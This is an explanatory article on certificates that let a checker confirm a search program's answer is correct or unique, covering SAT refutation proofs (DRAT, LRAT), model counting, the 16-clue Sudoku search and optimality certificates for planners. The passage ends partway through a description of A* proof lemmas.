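# Certificates that an AI search has found a correct answer, or the only one

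## What a certificate is, and why uniqueness is harder to certify than correctness

In computer science, a certificate is extra data that a program returns with its answer so that someone else can check a claim about the answer without trusting the program. Certificates matter most when the program searches. Much of artificial intelligence consists of searching a large space of candidates and returning one. A logic solver searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints, a planner for a sequence of actions, gradient descent for the weights of a neural network, and a language model for a text that answers a question. A complete search, given enough time, either finds an answer or establishes that none exists. A heuristic search, such as gradient descent or a language model, tries promising candidates and stops when it has something good enough or runs out of time.

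Bjørner, Heule and colleagues note in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, a report on a research seminar held in June 2025, that leading solvers for constraint and integer programming sometimes return solutions that break the constraints, or declare an answer optimal when it is not. Testing can reveal such bugs but cannot establish that none remain. A mathematical proof that the solver is correct would establish this, but the techniques inside modern solvers go far beyond what formal verification can handle. A certificate avoids the need for such a proof because it only has to show that a particular answer is right for a particular input.

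### Input, output, witness

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scheme that most later work follows. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user cannot tell whether y is correct. A certifying program also returns a witness w, the paper's word for the certificate. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. An output is correct if it meets a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a correct answer.

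Take the greatest common divisor of 30 and 21. The specification asks for the largest integer that divides both, and the program returns 3. Anyone can confirm that 3 divides 30 and 21. To rule out anything larger, the program also returns the numbers −2 and 3 as its witness, because

30·(−2) + 21·3 = −60 + 63 = 3.

Any number that divides both 30 and 21 also divides (−2)·30 + 3·21, which equals 3, so it cannot exceed 3. The program can get the coefficients −2 and 3 with little extra work from Euclid's method of repeated division. Dividing 30 by 21 leaves 9, dividing 21 by 9 leaves 3, and 3 divides 9 exactly. Reversing these steps gives 3 = 21 − 2·9 = 21 − 2·(30 − 21) = 3·21 − 2·30. The checker doesn't use Euclid's method. It does two divisions, two multiplications and an addition, and would accept the same witness if the program had guessed it.

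This works because the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. A user has to understand why the checker is sound, which takes one sentence to explain in this example. Someone who already has the coefficients −2 and 3 doesn't need the separate theorem that suitable coefficients exist for every pair of numbers. A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because the answer may be wrong, or it may be correct and only the witness faulty.

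McConnell and colleagues exclude two approaches that would technically fit the scheme. In the first, the program outputs a complete record of its own run, but this proves something only to a reader who already believes the program is correct. In the second, the checker solves the whole problem again, so the user has to trust a second program instead of the first.

In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, two of the four authors, a graph together with a drawing of it in which no two edges crossed. Their software library, LEDA, had reported that no such drawing existed. The algorithm was well known and correct, but the implementation had a bug that took them some days to find. They concluded that a yes-or-no answer to a complicated question is not enough, and began making the library's programs certify their answers. The checkers were short. LEDA's module for pairing off as many nodes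 of a graph as possible has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26.

Researchers disagree about how far to push the idea. McConnell and colleagues hold that for complex tasks only certifying algorithms are satisfactory. Fifteen years later, the panel at the 2025 seminar discussed whether undergraduate courses should teach that every algorithm ought to certify its output. According to Bjørner and colleagues, the general view was that this would be too extreme, because most algorithms still lack good certificates.

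A certificate reduces how much the user must trust, but the user still relies on the checker, the specification, the encoding that turns the real problem into symbols, and the hardware that runs the checker. These make up the trusted base, and each can fail. For example, a checker for a sorting program that tests only whether the output is in order will accept a sorted list of the wrong items. A program that can alter its input may produce a valid certificate for a different problem, so the checker needs its own copy of the original input. Checkers are often small enough to be formally proved correct. A verified checker will reject a false claim even if a faulty compiler or a cosmic ray caused an error during the solver's run, but no checker can detect that the specification describes the wrong problem.

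### A solution, no solution, only one solution

Text search shows how much depends on the claim a certificate has to support. The pattern "nan" occurs in "banana", starting at the third letter. That position is its own certificate, since the checker can look there and compare three letters. Claims of the form "this is a solution" are usually this easy to check. When version 4.2 of the mathematics program Mathematica was asked for the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, it returned 2. Substituting 2 into the first equation is enough to expose the error.

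A certificate that "nab" does not occur in "banana" has to rule out all four places where a three-letter pattern could start. McConnell and colleagues have the program return one mismatching letter for each place. To certify that "nan" occurs only once, the program returns the position where it occurs and a mismatch for each of the other three.

"No answer is better" is also a claim of absence, because it means that no candidate scores higher. The greatest common divisor was an example. The number 3 is a candidate because it divides both numbers, and the two coefficients rule out every larger one.

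In a text the number of possible positions grows only with the length of the text, so a list of mismatches stays manageable. In most search problems the number of candidates grows much faster. A logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables has 2^100 possible assignments, about 10^30, so a certificate has to rule out many at once rather than give a separate reason against each. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given the 300 names, a checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs. If no such group exists, there may still be a short certificate, of a kind that Marijn Heule mentioned at the 2025 seminar, which gives every user a colour so that no two friends share one. If 299 colours are enough, no 300 users can all be friends, because they would need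 300 different colours. But some networks need 300 or more colours even though they contain no such group, and for those this certificate does not exist.

### NP and co-NP

Complexity theory makes precise the question of whether short certificates always exist. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning one whose length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input size. "Does this formula have a satisfying assignment?" belongs to NP, because the assignment is the certificate. co-NP is the class in which every "no" has a short certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs to co-NP, because a satisfying assignment certifies the "no". The definition of co-NP does not guarantee a short certificate for the "yes", that the formula is unsatisfiable.

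If every unsatisfiable formula had a short, quickly checkable certificate, unsatisfiability would belong to NP. Unsatisfiability is also complete for co-NP, which means that every question in co-NP translates efficiently into a question about whether some formula is unsatisfiable. All of co-NP would therefore lie inside NP. Exchanging "yes" and "no" throughout gives the reverse inclusion, so the two classes would be equal. In a closely related result for programs, McConnell and colleagues prove that if both the "yes" and the "no" answers to a question have short, quickly checkable witnesses, the question lies in both NP and co-NP.

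Most complexity theorists expect NP and co-NP to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P, the class of questions that efficient algorithms can answer, differs from NP, because if P and NP were equal, co-NP would equal them too. On 3 December 2026 Fortnow described the better-known P versus NP question as still open and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The obstacle to short certificates of absence therefore depends on the unproved assumption that NP and co-NP differ.

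This obstacle also applies only in the worst case. Fortnow points out that even if P and NP differ, logic solvers could keep working well on the problems people care about. McConnell and colleagues declined a suggestion to limit the length of witnesses, because long ones can be useful. Their example is the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities. A heuristic found the tour but could not prove that it was the shortest. A separate computation proved this by dividing all possible tours into parts and showing that no part contained a shorter one.

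### Ruling out a second solution

"This is the only solution" combines a claim of existence with a claim of absence: here is a solution, and there is no other. Take three constraints on two true-or-false variables:

- a or b
- not-a or b
- a or not-b

Setting both variables to true satisfies all three. We can show that nothing else does by adding a fourth constraint that forbids exactly this answer, "not-a or not-b", and proving that the enlarged set has no solution. It has none because the first two constraints force b to be true and the last two force it to be false. A proof that a set of constraints has no solution is called a refutation, and the certificate of uniqueness is the answer plus the refutation. Logic solvers can record refutations as they run.

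In the worst case, having one solution does not make it any easier to exclude a second. The textbook *The Theory of Computation* gives a reduction that turns the question of whether a formula E is unsatisfiable into the question of whether a new formula has only one solution. If E has n variables, the new formula adds one more and requires E to hold if any of the n + 1 variables is true. Setting every variable to false satisfies the new formula, whatever E is, and any other assignment has to satisfy E. All-false is therefore the only solution if E is unsatisfiable, but if E has a solution, that solution with the extra variable set to true is a second one.

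So the new formula has exactly one solution if and only if E has none. Finding the first solution takes no search, but proving that there is no other is as hard as refuting E. If every formula with exactly one solution had a short certificate of uniqueness, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short refutation, and NP would equal co-NP.

Unique satisfiability is the question of whether a formula has exactly one solution. Hudry and Lobstein (2022) summarise what is known about its difficulty in *On the Complexity of Determining Whether there is a Unique Hamiltonian Cycle*. It is co-NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for everything in co-NP. (They use a loose notion of hardness under which co-NP-hard and NP-hard mean the same thing. The textbook's direct translation is stronger, and the conclusion about short certificates needs the stronger version.) Unique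 satisfiability is also in DP, the class of questions that combine one NP condition with one co-NP condition. Here the NP condition is that at least one solution exists, and the co-NP condition is that no two different solutions exist. DP contains all of NP and all of co-NP, not just their overlap.

Nobody knows whether unique satisfiability is among the hardest problems in DP. In *On the Unique Satisfiability Problem*, Blass and Gurevich studied the question under the assumption that NP and co-NP differ, and found that the answer is yes relative to one oracle and no relative to another. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers some fixed question in a single step. Many proof methods work equally well whichever oracle is present, so none of them can settle a question whose answer depends on the oracle.

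Blass and Gurevich defined the class US, for "unique polynomial time", because unique satisfiability did not fit neatly into the existing classes, according to Lagerkvist and Nordh (2019) in *On the Strength of Uniqueness Quantification in Primitive Positive Formulas*. US contains the problems that ask whether exactly one candidate passes an efficient check, and unique satisfiability is complete for it. Deciding whether there is only one *best* answer appears to be harder still. Deciding whether a travelling salesman has a single shortest tour is complete for a class that allows many successive calls to a solver for NP problems, and that class contains all of DP.

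### What counts as another solution

A claim of uniqueness has no definite meaning until the specification defines when two answers are the same. Hudry and Lobstein study Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. A route through ten points can be written as a list in twenty ways, because the list can start at any point and run in either direction. A checker that compared these lists would count one route as twenty solutions. When Hudry and Lobstein translate the problem into a logical formula, they fix the starting point and require that point 2 come before point 3. Each route then has exactly one written form, so the formula has a unique solution exactly when the network has a unique route.

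Which answers should count as the same depends on the problem. If the connections are one-way, the reversed route is a different route or no route at all, and treating the two as equal would be an error. The constraints that remove duplicates also become part of the trusted base. If one of them deletes every written form of some answer, the checker will accept a false claim of uniqueness because the refutation itself is valid. Some recent methods therefore attach a small certificate to each such constraint. Stefan Szeider presented one of these methods for graph searches at the 2025 seminar, using a relabelling of the graph's points as evidence.

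A unique answer can have more than one certificate. The greatest common divisor of 30 and 21 can only be 3, but 30·(−2) + 21·3 and 30·5 + 21·(−7) both equal 3, and either pair of coefficients certifies the answer.

### Searches that stop, and samples that pass

A heuristic search that stops without an answer establishes very little. McConnell and colleagues describe a naive solver that tries random assignments until one satisfies the formula. When it succeeds, the assignment is a perfect certificate. When the formula is unsatisfiable, it runs forever. Someone who switches it off after an hour cannot tell whether no solution exists or the solver had not found one yet, and its history contains nothing for a checker to examine. Gradient descent that settles on one set of weights, or a language model that offers one proof, has a similar limitation. The result may be correct, and even the only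 one, but the search provides no evidence about the candidates it never visited.

People often have a statistical guarantee instead of a certificate, meaning a bound that holds with a stated probability over random samples. The simplest is the rule of three. If a system fails on an unknown fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. When p equals 3/n, this is close to e^(−3), or about 0.05. So if all n tests pass, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For a thousand tests, the bound is 0.3%.

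That is useful information, and it differs from a certificate in kind. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a million further inputs would bring 3,000 failures, and the bound does not help to pick out which. It also holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. An attacker who chooses inputs on purpose is not sampling from it, and neither is a user whose needs have changed since the tests were run. (Some checkers use randomness too, among them those in interactive proofs, but there the chance of error comes from the checker's own coin tosses and the bound holds for every input.)

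McConnell and colleagues describe the gap precisely for randomised algorithms. If an algorithm answered correctly at least three times in four, and each correct answer came with a witness that a deterministic checker could confirm in no more time than the algorithm took, one could rerun the algorithm until the checker accepted. This would take an average of at most four-thirds runs and never yield a wrong answer. For many randomised algorithms, nobody knows how to turn one that is usually right into one that is always right.

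The difference is easiest to overlook when the claim is uniqueness. Suppose a heuristic search starts from a thousand random points and returns the same answer every time. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance that one more random start would lead to a different answer. This bound only describes where the search tends to go. There could still be a second solution that the search can reach from one starting point in a million, or from none.

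## A logic solver that proves a puzzle has one solution

A logic solver can certify that a Sudoku puzzle is proper, meaning that it has exactly one solution. The solver works on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A clause joins variables, some of them negated, with "or". One translation of Sudoku uses 729 variables, one for each pairing of a cell with a digit. Its clauses require every cell to hold exactly one digit and forbid repeats in any row, column or box. Each printed clue adds another clause.

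As in the earlier two-variable example, we take any solution the solver finds and add a *blocking clause* that forbids exactly that solution. If the solver then proves that the enlarged list of clauses has no solution, the first solution is the only one. In Sudoku, the blocking clause requires at least one of the 81 cells to hold a different digit.

Three variables are enough to show how the solver reaches the refutation. Take these four clauses:

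1. a or b
2. not-a or b
3. not-b or c
4. not-a or not-c

The assignment a false, b true, c true satisfies all four clauses. Any other assignment makes a true, b false or c false, so clause 5, the blocking clause, is "a or not-b or not-c".

Suppose the solver tries setting b to false. Clause 1 forces a to be true, which breaks clause 2, so b must be true. The solver records this as clause 6, a *learned clause* consisting of b alone. With b true, clause 3 forces c to be true, and clause 4 then forces a to be false. This makes all three parts of clause 5 false, so the five clauses have no solution. The original four therefore have only one.

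### Replaying the refutation

Each forced value in this example came from unit propagation, the rule that when all but one part of a clause are false, the remaining part must be true. A solver's proof consists mostly of the clauses it learned, in order, ending with the empty clause, which can't be satisfied because it has no parts. To test each new clause, the checker assumes the clause is false and propagates. If it reaches a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier clauses. This test is called reverse unit propagation (RUP).

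The proof for the example has two steps, "b" and the empty clause. The checker can verify them without a record of why the solver tried b first. But the log can't leave out "b", because propagation needs a clause with only one part to start from, and clauses 1 to 5 all have at least two.

Earlier proof formats recorded exactly how the solver combined old clauses into each new one. Such proofs are easy to check but hard to get out of a modern solver, according to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016). With RUP, the solver only has to write down the clauses. The DRAT format, which became the standard, also lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs and add some clauses that pass a weaker test than RUP. With either format, the checker has to work out which clauses propagate, and it may have to process thousands of forced values to confirm one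 step.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced the LRAT format to remove that search. Each step names the clauses to use, in order. With a, b and c numbered 1, 2 and 3, the example becomes:

```
6 2 0 1 2 0
7 0 6 3 4 5 0
```

The first line adds clause 6, which contains only variable 2 (b), and gives clauses 1 and 2 as the reason. The second adds clause 7, which is empty, and gives clauses 6, 3, 4 and 5 as the reason. The zeros mark the ends of lists. A program that follows these instructions is simple enough to prove correct, and Cruz-Filipe and colleagues produced two verified checkers, one in Coq and one in ACL2. Both are proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs written in a formal language.

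In their arrangement, the solver writes a DRAT proof, an unverified program called DRAT-trim adds hints, and a verified checker reads the result. The correctness theorem for the Coq checker covers every possible sequence of hints, so a mistake by DRAT-trim may make the checker reject a true claim but cannot make it accept a false one.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers, including DRAT-trim. Philipp had AI agents write verified checkers for several kinds of solver. The new LRAT checker has been proved to accept only if the bytes of the input file describe a formula with no solution.

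In an earlier version, the theorem did not cover the printing stage. A test that deliberately swapped the program's exit calls produced a checker that still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp's agents extended the theorem, and now only the few lines that write out the verdict have to be trusted.

### Steps that delete solutions

A RUP step never removes a solution, because the new clause follows from the old ones. The weaker test in DRAT, resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT), ensures only that a formula that had a solution still has one, though perhaps fewer than before. The test uses one part of the new clause, called the pivot. For every existing clause that contains the opposite of the pivot, the checker joins the new clause to the rest of the old one and requires the result to pass RUP. If every result passes, any solution that violates the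 new clause can be repaired by switching the pivot.

Adding a clause that passes the RAT test can remove solutions, which can invalidate a uniqueness proof. For example, the formula "a or b" has three solutions. The new clause "a" passes the RAT test automatically because no clause contains not-a, and it removes the solution in which a is false. The clause "b" passes in the same way and leaves only the solution in which both are true. If the user then added the blocking clause "not-a or not-b", the solver would prove that no solutions remain, and a formula with three solutions would appear to have one.

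If the blocking clause is there from the start, the checker must test "a or not-b" before it can accept "a", because the blocking clause contains not-a. Propagation finds no contradiction, so the step fails. The blocking clause therefore has to be part of the original formula that the checker reads. RAT steps are then harmless, because a refutation only has to show that no solution is left.

CD4, a published tool that converts formulas into a form that makes their solutions easy to count, had a version of this flaw. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues describe it in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025). CD4's certification relied on DRAT-trim to show that certain clauses followed from the input, but DRAT-trim also accepted RAT clauses. Their example has three variables and the single clause "x1 or x3", which has six solutions. Adding "x2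 or not-x3" passes the RAT test but leaves only four. Bryant and colleagues confirmed that a faulty or malicious version of CD4 could get a wrong result accepted this way, and fixed this by adding an option to DRAT-trim that allows only RUP steps.

Symmetry breaking deliberately removes solutions. If a puzzle stays the same when two of its parts change places, the solver can examine one arrangement and skip its mirror image. This is also safe once the blocking clause is in the formula. If the puzzle has only one solution, adding the blocking clause removes no symmetries. Every symmetry of a formula turns solutions into solutions, so it must map the only solution to itself, which leaves the blocking clause unchanged. If a symmetry maps the first solution to a different one, the solver can no longer use that symmetry after the blocking clause is added.

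### Counting to one

The other way to prove uniqueness is to count the solutions and certify that the count is one. A model counter returns the number of solutions of a formula, usually without listing them. A user cannot detect an error from the number alone. Bryant and colleagues devised a certificate for the count, CPOG, based on a circuit that has the same solutions as the formula and makes them easy to count.

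The circuit is built from "and" and "or" gates that follow two rules. The inputs of an "and" gate must depend on different variables, so their solution counts multiply. The inputs of an "or" gate must never be true together, so their counts add, after each is doubled for every variable it leaves free. For example, "a or b" can be written as "a, or (not-a and b)". The first part has two solutions because b is free, and the second has one, so the total is three.

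A CPOG certificate shows that the gates obey these restrictions, that every solution of the formula satisfies the circuit, and that every solution of the circuit satisfies the formula. For the four-clause example, the circuit can be a single gate, "not-a and b and c", with a count of one. To show that the formula implies this circuit, the proof has to refute the formula together with the circuit's negation, "a or not-b or not-c", which is the blocking clause again. This hard half of the counting proof is therefore the same refutation as before. The other half is checked by substituting the solution into the clauses.

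Counting solutions is therefore an indirect and usually slow way to certify an ordinary puzzle. Bryant and colleagues tested their tools on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition. The program D4 produced circuits for 123 of them within its time limit, and the tools fully verified 111. Generating and checking a proof took a median of 12.5 times as long as D4 had taken, and 177 times as long in the worst case. The very high ratios tended to occur for formulas with very few solutions, which include those for puzzles with only one.

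For seven more formulas, the researchers could prove only that the circuit implies the formula. With a count of one, this would prove that a solution exists, but not that it is the only one. In thousands of runs during the project, they never saw D4 produce a wrong result.

Counting solutions is more useful when the solution is unique only up to relabelling. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) turn CPOG certificates into theorems in the proof assistant Lean. One theorem concerns networks of 13 points in which no three points are all connected to each other and every five include at least two that are connected. Only one such network exists if relabelled copies count as the same. A SAT formula treats each relabelling as a separate solution, so blocking one would still leave the others.

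Fichte and Szeider use Burnside's lemma, which says that the number of essentially different objects is the average, over all relabellings, of the number of objects each relabelling leaves unchanged. For example, there are eight possible networks on three points. The relabelling that moves nothing leaves all eight unchanged, each of the three swaps leaves four, and each of the two rotations leaves two. The average is (8 + 3·4 + 2·2)/6 = 4, so there are four essentially different networks on three points. For the 13-point problem, they combined 113 certified counts and got an average of exactly one. A separate check identified the network, which has its points arranged in a circle, with each connected to the points one and five places away. Lean processed the proof in 79 seconds.

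An encoding mistake can change a solution count more easily than it can undo a refutation. Adding clauses or variables to an unsatisfiable formula leaves it unsatisfiable, but one extra variable that appears in no clause doubles the number of solutions, so a puzzle with one solution would seem to have two. A checker can also be wrong. Fichte and Szeider found that CPOG's fast, unverified checker reported a wrong count on 7 of 91 certificates because it mishandled fractions. The verified checker got all 91 right, although its correctness proof had depended on two unproved lemmas, which they then proved.

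### What the proofs cost

SAT proofs became famous for their size. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, and the proof of impossibility was 200 terabytes. A year later Heule solved Schur Number Five, which allows five colours and forbids a + b = c within any one of them. The largest range that works is 1 to 160. That proof was ten times larger, at two petabytes, and a formally verified checker accepted it.

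Nobody reads these proofs. At the 2025 seminar, the moderator asked Heule whether producing them was really the point. According to Bjørner and colleagues' summary, he answered that finding a proof is hard, but trimming it and checking the shorter version is easier. He called trimming the key to the success of SAT proof logging.

For everyday problems the overhead is now small. Bryant and colleagues describe the slowdown from writing a SAT proof as slight, and the overhead of checking it as very small when the solver itself supplies hints. Checking an LRAT proof now takes less time than finding it with the solver CaDiCaL, according to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026). A verified checker no longer has to be slower than an unverified one. Philipp's verified checker matches the fastest unverified one on a single processor thread and beats it on eight.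 The annual SAT competition has required proofs for years.

The 2024 hardware model checking competition also required every entrant in one track to supply certificates. Hardware model checkers determine whether a chip design can ever reach a bad state, over any number of steps. Each certificate is a second circuit that simulates the original design, together with a property that holds at the start, is preserved by every step and excludes the bad state. A SAT solver can check these conditions, so a few refutations cover runs of unlimited length. Armin Biere told the 2025 seminar that producing and checking the certificates had added little overhead, and that the winner outperformed the previous state of the art while producing them. The published summary of the talk gives no percentages, so the claim of low overhead is Biere's judgement.

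Proof checking is less advanced for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic and other theories. At the same seminar, Haniel Barbosa said these solvers run about thirty procedures that are each as hard as SAT solving, and that checking their proofs still takes more computation than it should.

### The search for a 16-clue Sudoku

It is easy to certify that one Sudoku has a single solution, but showing that no 16-clue puzzle does took a supercomputer most of 2011. For *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012) searched every completed grid for 16 cells that would determine the rest. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids, but only about 5.5 billion remain after merging those that differ only by symmetries such as renaming the digits.

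The search relies on *unavoidable sets*, which are groups of cells in a completed grid that must contain at least one clue for the puzzle to have a unique solution. Suppose a grid has 1 and 2 at the top corners of a rectangle and 2 and 1 at the bottom corners, and the rectangle spans only two boxes. Exchanging the 1s and 2s gives another valid grid, so at least one of those four cells must hold a clue. The program collected up to 384 such sets for each grid and listed every choice of 16 cells that included at least one cell from each set. It then ran a Sudoku solver on each choice and found a second solution every time. The search used 7.1 million core hours.

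The evidence for the result comes from testing. McGuire and colleagues minimally changed their program to look for 17-clue puzzles, ran it on every grid known to contain one, and recovered all the known puzzles. They also stepped through the code line by line in a debugger. However, they used six successive versions of the program during the search, because they were competing with other groups and each version was faster.

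They published the source code, and their log files record how many candidate sets the program found in each grid and how long it took. A sceptic can use these to repeat the search, but the paper doesn't describe a proof that a checker could replay.

In principle, each grid could have a certificate that no 16-clue puzzle has it as its only solution. Any other valid grid differs from it in some set of cells, and a puzzle with only one solution must have a clue in that set. The certificate would list enough alternative grids and prove that no 16 cells can touch every one of the resulting sets. A checker can confirm directly that each alternative grid is valid. The search program computed some of these grids, since its solver found two solutions for each surviving candidate, but the logs did not keep them. A complete proof would need 5.5 billion such certificates, plus a proof that the catalogue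 of grids is complete.

Scientific American's *Mathematician Claims Breakthrough in Sudoku Puzzle* reported that mathematicians at a conference in Boston soon after the announcement thought the proof was probably valid. An article in The Conversation also described it as far more likely to be right than wrong, but warned that huge computations deserve suspicion, especially when the result is that something doesn't exist.

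Independent evidence also made a 16-clue puzzle very unlikely, without excluding it. Such a puzzle would give 65 different 17-clue puzzles with the same solution, one for each cell that could become the extra clue, and no known grid contained more than 29. Researchers have since produced real proofs for some older searches. In 1986 Lam, Thiel and Swiercz reported ruling out one possible feature of a projective plane of order 10, a kind of finite geometry. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* later revisited the same case with SAT.

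### From the puzzle to the clauses

If the translation from puzzle to clauses is faulty, even a flawless refutation applies to the wrong problem. Philipp found a solver that produced valid refutations of a problem other than the one it was given.

One remedy is to prove the translation correct by hand, in a proof assistant. *An End-To-End Verification of Keller's Conjecture* (Gallicchio, Codel and colleagues, 2026) does this for Keller's 1930 conjecture that whenever unit cubes fill n-dimensional space without gaps or overlaps, two of them share a complete face. The conjecture holds up to seven dimensions and fails from eight onwards. A SAT solver had settled the seven-dimensional case in 2020, but parts of the translation from geometry to clauses had been worked out only on paper.

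Gallicchio and colleagues proved the whole argument in Lean. The reduction from geometry took about 3,000 lines and the SAT encoding only 150. They found symmetry arguments more tedious to formalise than they look on paper, because each new step has to preserve everything that earlier steps fixed. They therefore wrote as many of these arguments as they could in SR, an extension of DRAT that a program can check. One symmetry could not be expressed in SR, so they proved the steps that used it in Lean.

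A proof that a puzzle has no solution requires a translation in which every solution of the puzzle would appear as some solution of the formula. A proof that the puzzle has only one solution also requires that any two different puzzle solutions differ in the variables that the blocking clause mentions.

Helper variables cause the opposite problem. The Keller encoding assigns colours to points, and a helper variable may be true only if two points have the same colour in a certain position, but it can be false even when they do. One colouring can therefore correspond to several solutions of the formula. This does no harm when refuting the whole formula, but it would inflate a count of solutions. It would also let the same colouring reappear as a second solution if the blocking clause included the helpers, so that clause should mention only the variables that describe the answer. Fichte and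 Szeider avoid helper variables and require the user to prove that formula solutions and real objects correspond one to one. For Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, the encoding and this proof took 983 lines of Lean.

Few users will write that much for each new puzzle. Many describe their problem in a high-level language, and a program called a grounder expands the description into clauses. For example, it turns "every pigeon sits in a hole" into a separate statement for each pigeon. In *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) built a grounder that logs every rewriting step and a checker that replays the log. Each rewriting rule preserves equivalence for the given input data, so the clauses have exactly the same solutions as the description. A uniqueness claim needs this because rules that preserved only satisfiability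 could change the number of solutions.

Logging added very little to the grounder's running time, and checking usually took two to three times as long as grounding. Memory was a bigger problem. The grounder handled 505 of 515 test problems, and the checker ran out of memory on 66 of those. The checker is a prototype that has not been formally proved correct, and it accepts only descriptions in a restricted form. Rewriting a general description into that form can require extra symbols, and the certificate doesn't cover this step.

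The proof also cannot show that the description itself is correct. In one of Van Caudenberg and colleagues' examples, two pigeons have to fit into one hole without sharing, which is impossible. If the input data also list the first pigeon as a hole, the problem has a solution, because the description has no rule that a pigeon cannot be a hole.

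## A planner that proves no cheaper plan exists

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. If it returns a plan with a cost of 4, a checker can follow the plan and add up the costs. The claim that no plan costs less is harder to check because it covers every alternative, including those the planner never examined.

A planner must find the cheapest route from s to t on a map with four points, s, a, b and t. The certificate gives each point a number called its potential, which is 0 for s, 1 for a, 3 for b and 4 for t. Along every road, the potential may rise by at most the road's cost. The road's slack is its cost minus the rise in potential.

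| Road | Cost | Rise in potential | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s→b | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| a→t | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| b→t | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every route from s to t climbs from potential 0 to potential 4, so

cost of route = 4 + total slack along the route.

Since no slack is negative, no route costs less than 4. The route s→b→t costs exactly 4, so it is optimal. The checker looks at each road once and doesn't list the routes. Thirty copies of this map joined end to end would have 2^30 routes, about a billion, but only 120 roads to check.

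The checker can use the same numbers to confirm that the best route is unique. A route costs 4 only if every road on it has zero slack. The road from a to t has a slack of 1, so any route through a costs at least 5, which leaves only s→b→t. If the road from a to t cost 3 instead, every slack would be zero and the checker would find two optimal routes. On a map this small, the optimality certificate is enough to prove uniqueness without a separate refutation.

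### From potentials to an invariant

A typical planning task has a list of facts that can be true or false, and a list of actions. Each action requires certain facts to be true, makes some facts true and others false, and has a cost. Planners rarely work from a map of every state, and there are usually far too many possible states for a certificate to give each one its own potential.

Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed two ways to certify optimal plans. One can make the task exponentially larger, and the other works only with some planning methods. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, developed a more general certificate. It uses an *invariant*, a condition on a state together with the cost of reaching it. To show that no plan costs less than B, the planner proves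 that:

- the initial state, at cost 0, satisfies the invariant
- if a state and its cost satisfy the invariant, the next state and its cost also satisfy it, whichever action the plan takes
- no goal state with a cost below B satisfies the invariant.

A plan that cost less than B would start inside the invariant, stay inside it at every step and end outside it, which is impossible.

On the map, the invariant is "the cost so far is at least the potential of the current point". It holds at s, where both are 0, and it still holds after each step because no road raises the potential by more than its cost. The potential at t is 4, so the cost of reaching t is at least 4. The invariant may also allow combinations of state and cost that no plan can reach, which is harmless as long as none of them pairs a goal state with a cost below the bound.

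To prove that a plan of cost B is optimal, it is enough to show that the plan is valid and that no plan costs strictly less than B. Helmert and Schindler (2026), in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*, point out that a strict bound also works when costs are fractions and there is no next-lower cost to exclude. They show that these certificates are a special case of those used for hardware. Both kinds rely on a property that every step preserves. Their translation stores the running cost as extra bits in a circuit and treats reaching the goal at a cost below B as the bad state.

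A proof that every plan costs at least B doesn't rule out a second plan that costs exactly B. To check for one, we could add facts to the task that track whether the actions so far match the known plan, and count the goal as reached only if the plan differs from it. If costs are whole numbers, a certificate that every plan for this new task costs at least B + 1 would prove that the known plan is the only optimal one. This is the planning counterpart of a blocking clause. Many tasks would fail the test for the uninteresting reason that two independent actions can often be done in either order.

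### What A* has to write down

A* is the most common search method for optimal planning. It keeps a list of *open* states, which it has reached but not yet explored. Explored states are *closed*. For each open state, A* adds the cost so far to a heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost, and it explores the state with the lowest total first. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first goal state that A* takes off the list gives an optimal plan.

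Suppose the heuristic on our map estimates a remaining cost of 4 from a and 1 from b. After exploring s, A* estimates a total cost of 1 + 4 = 5 through a and 3 + 1 = 4 through b. It explores b, reaches t at a cost of 4 and stops without exploring a.

The invariant that A* writes down covers the closed states directly: s at a cost of at least 0, b at a cost of at least 3, and t at a cost of at least 4. For the open state a, the heuristic has to prove that continuing from there can't lead to a cheaper plan. Dold and colleagues therefore require the heuristic to supply an invariant of its own, with three lemmas:

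- The *state lemma* says that the evaluated state satisfies this invariant if the cost so far is at least B minus the heuristic's estimate.
- The *inductivity lemma* says that every action preserves the invariant.
- The *goal lemma* says that no goal state below cost B satisfies it.

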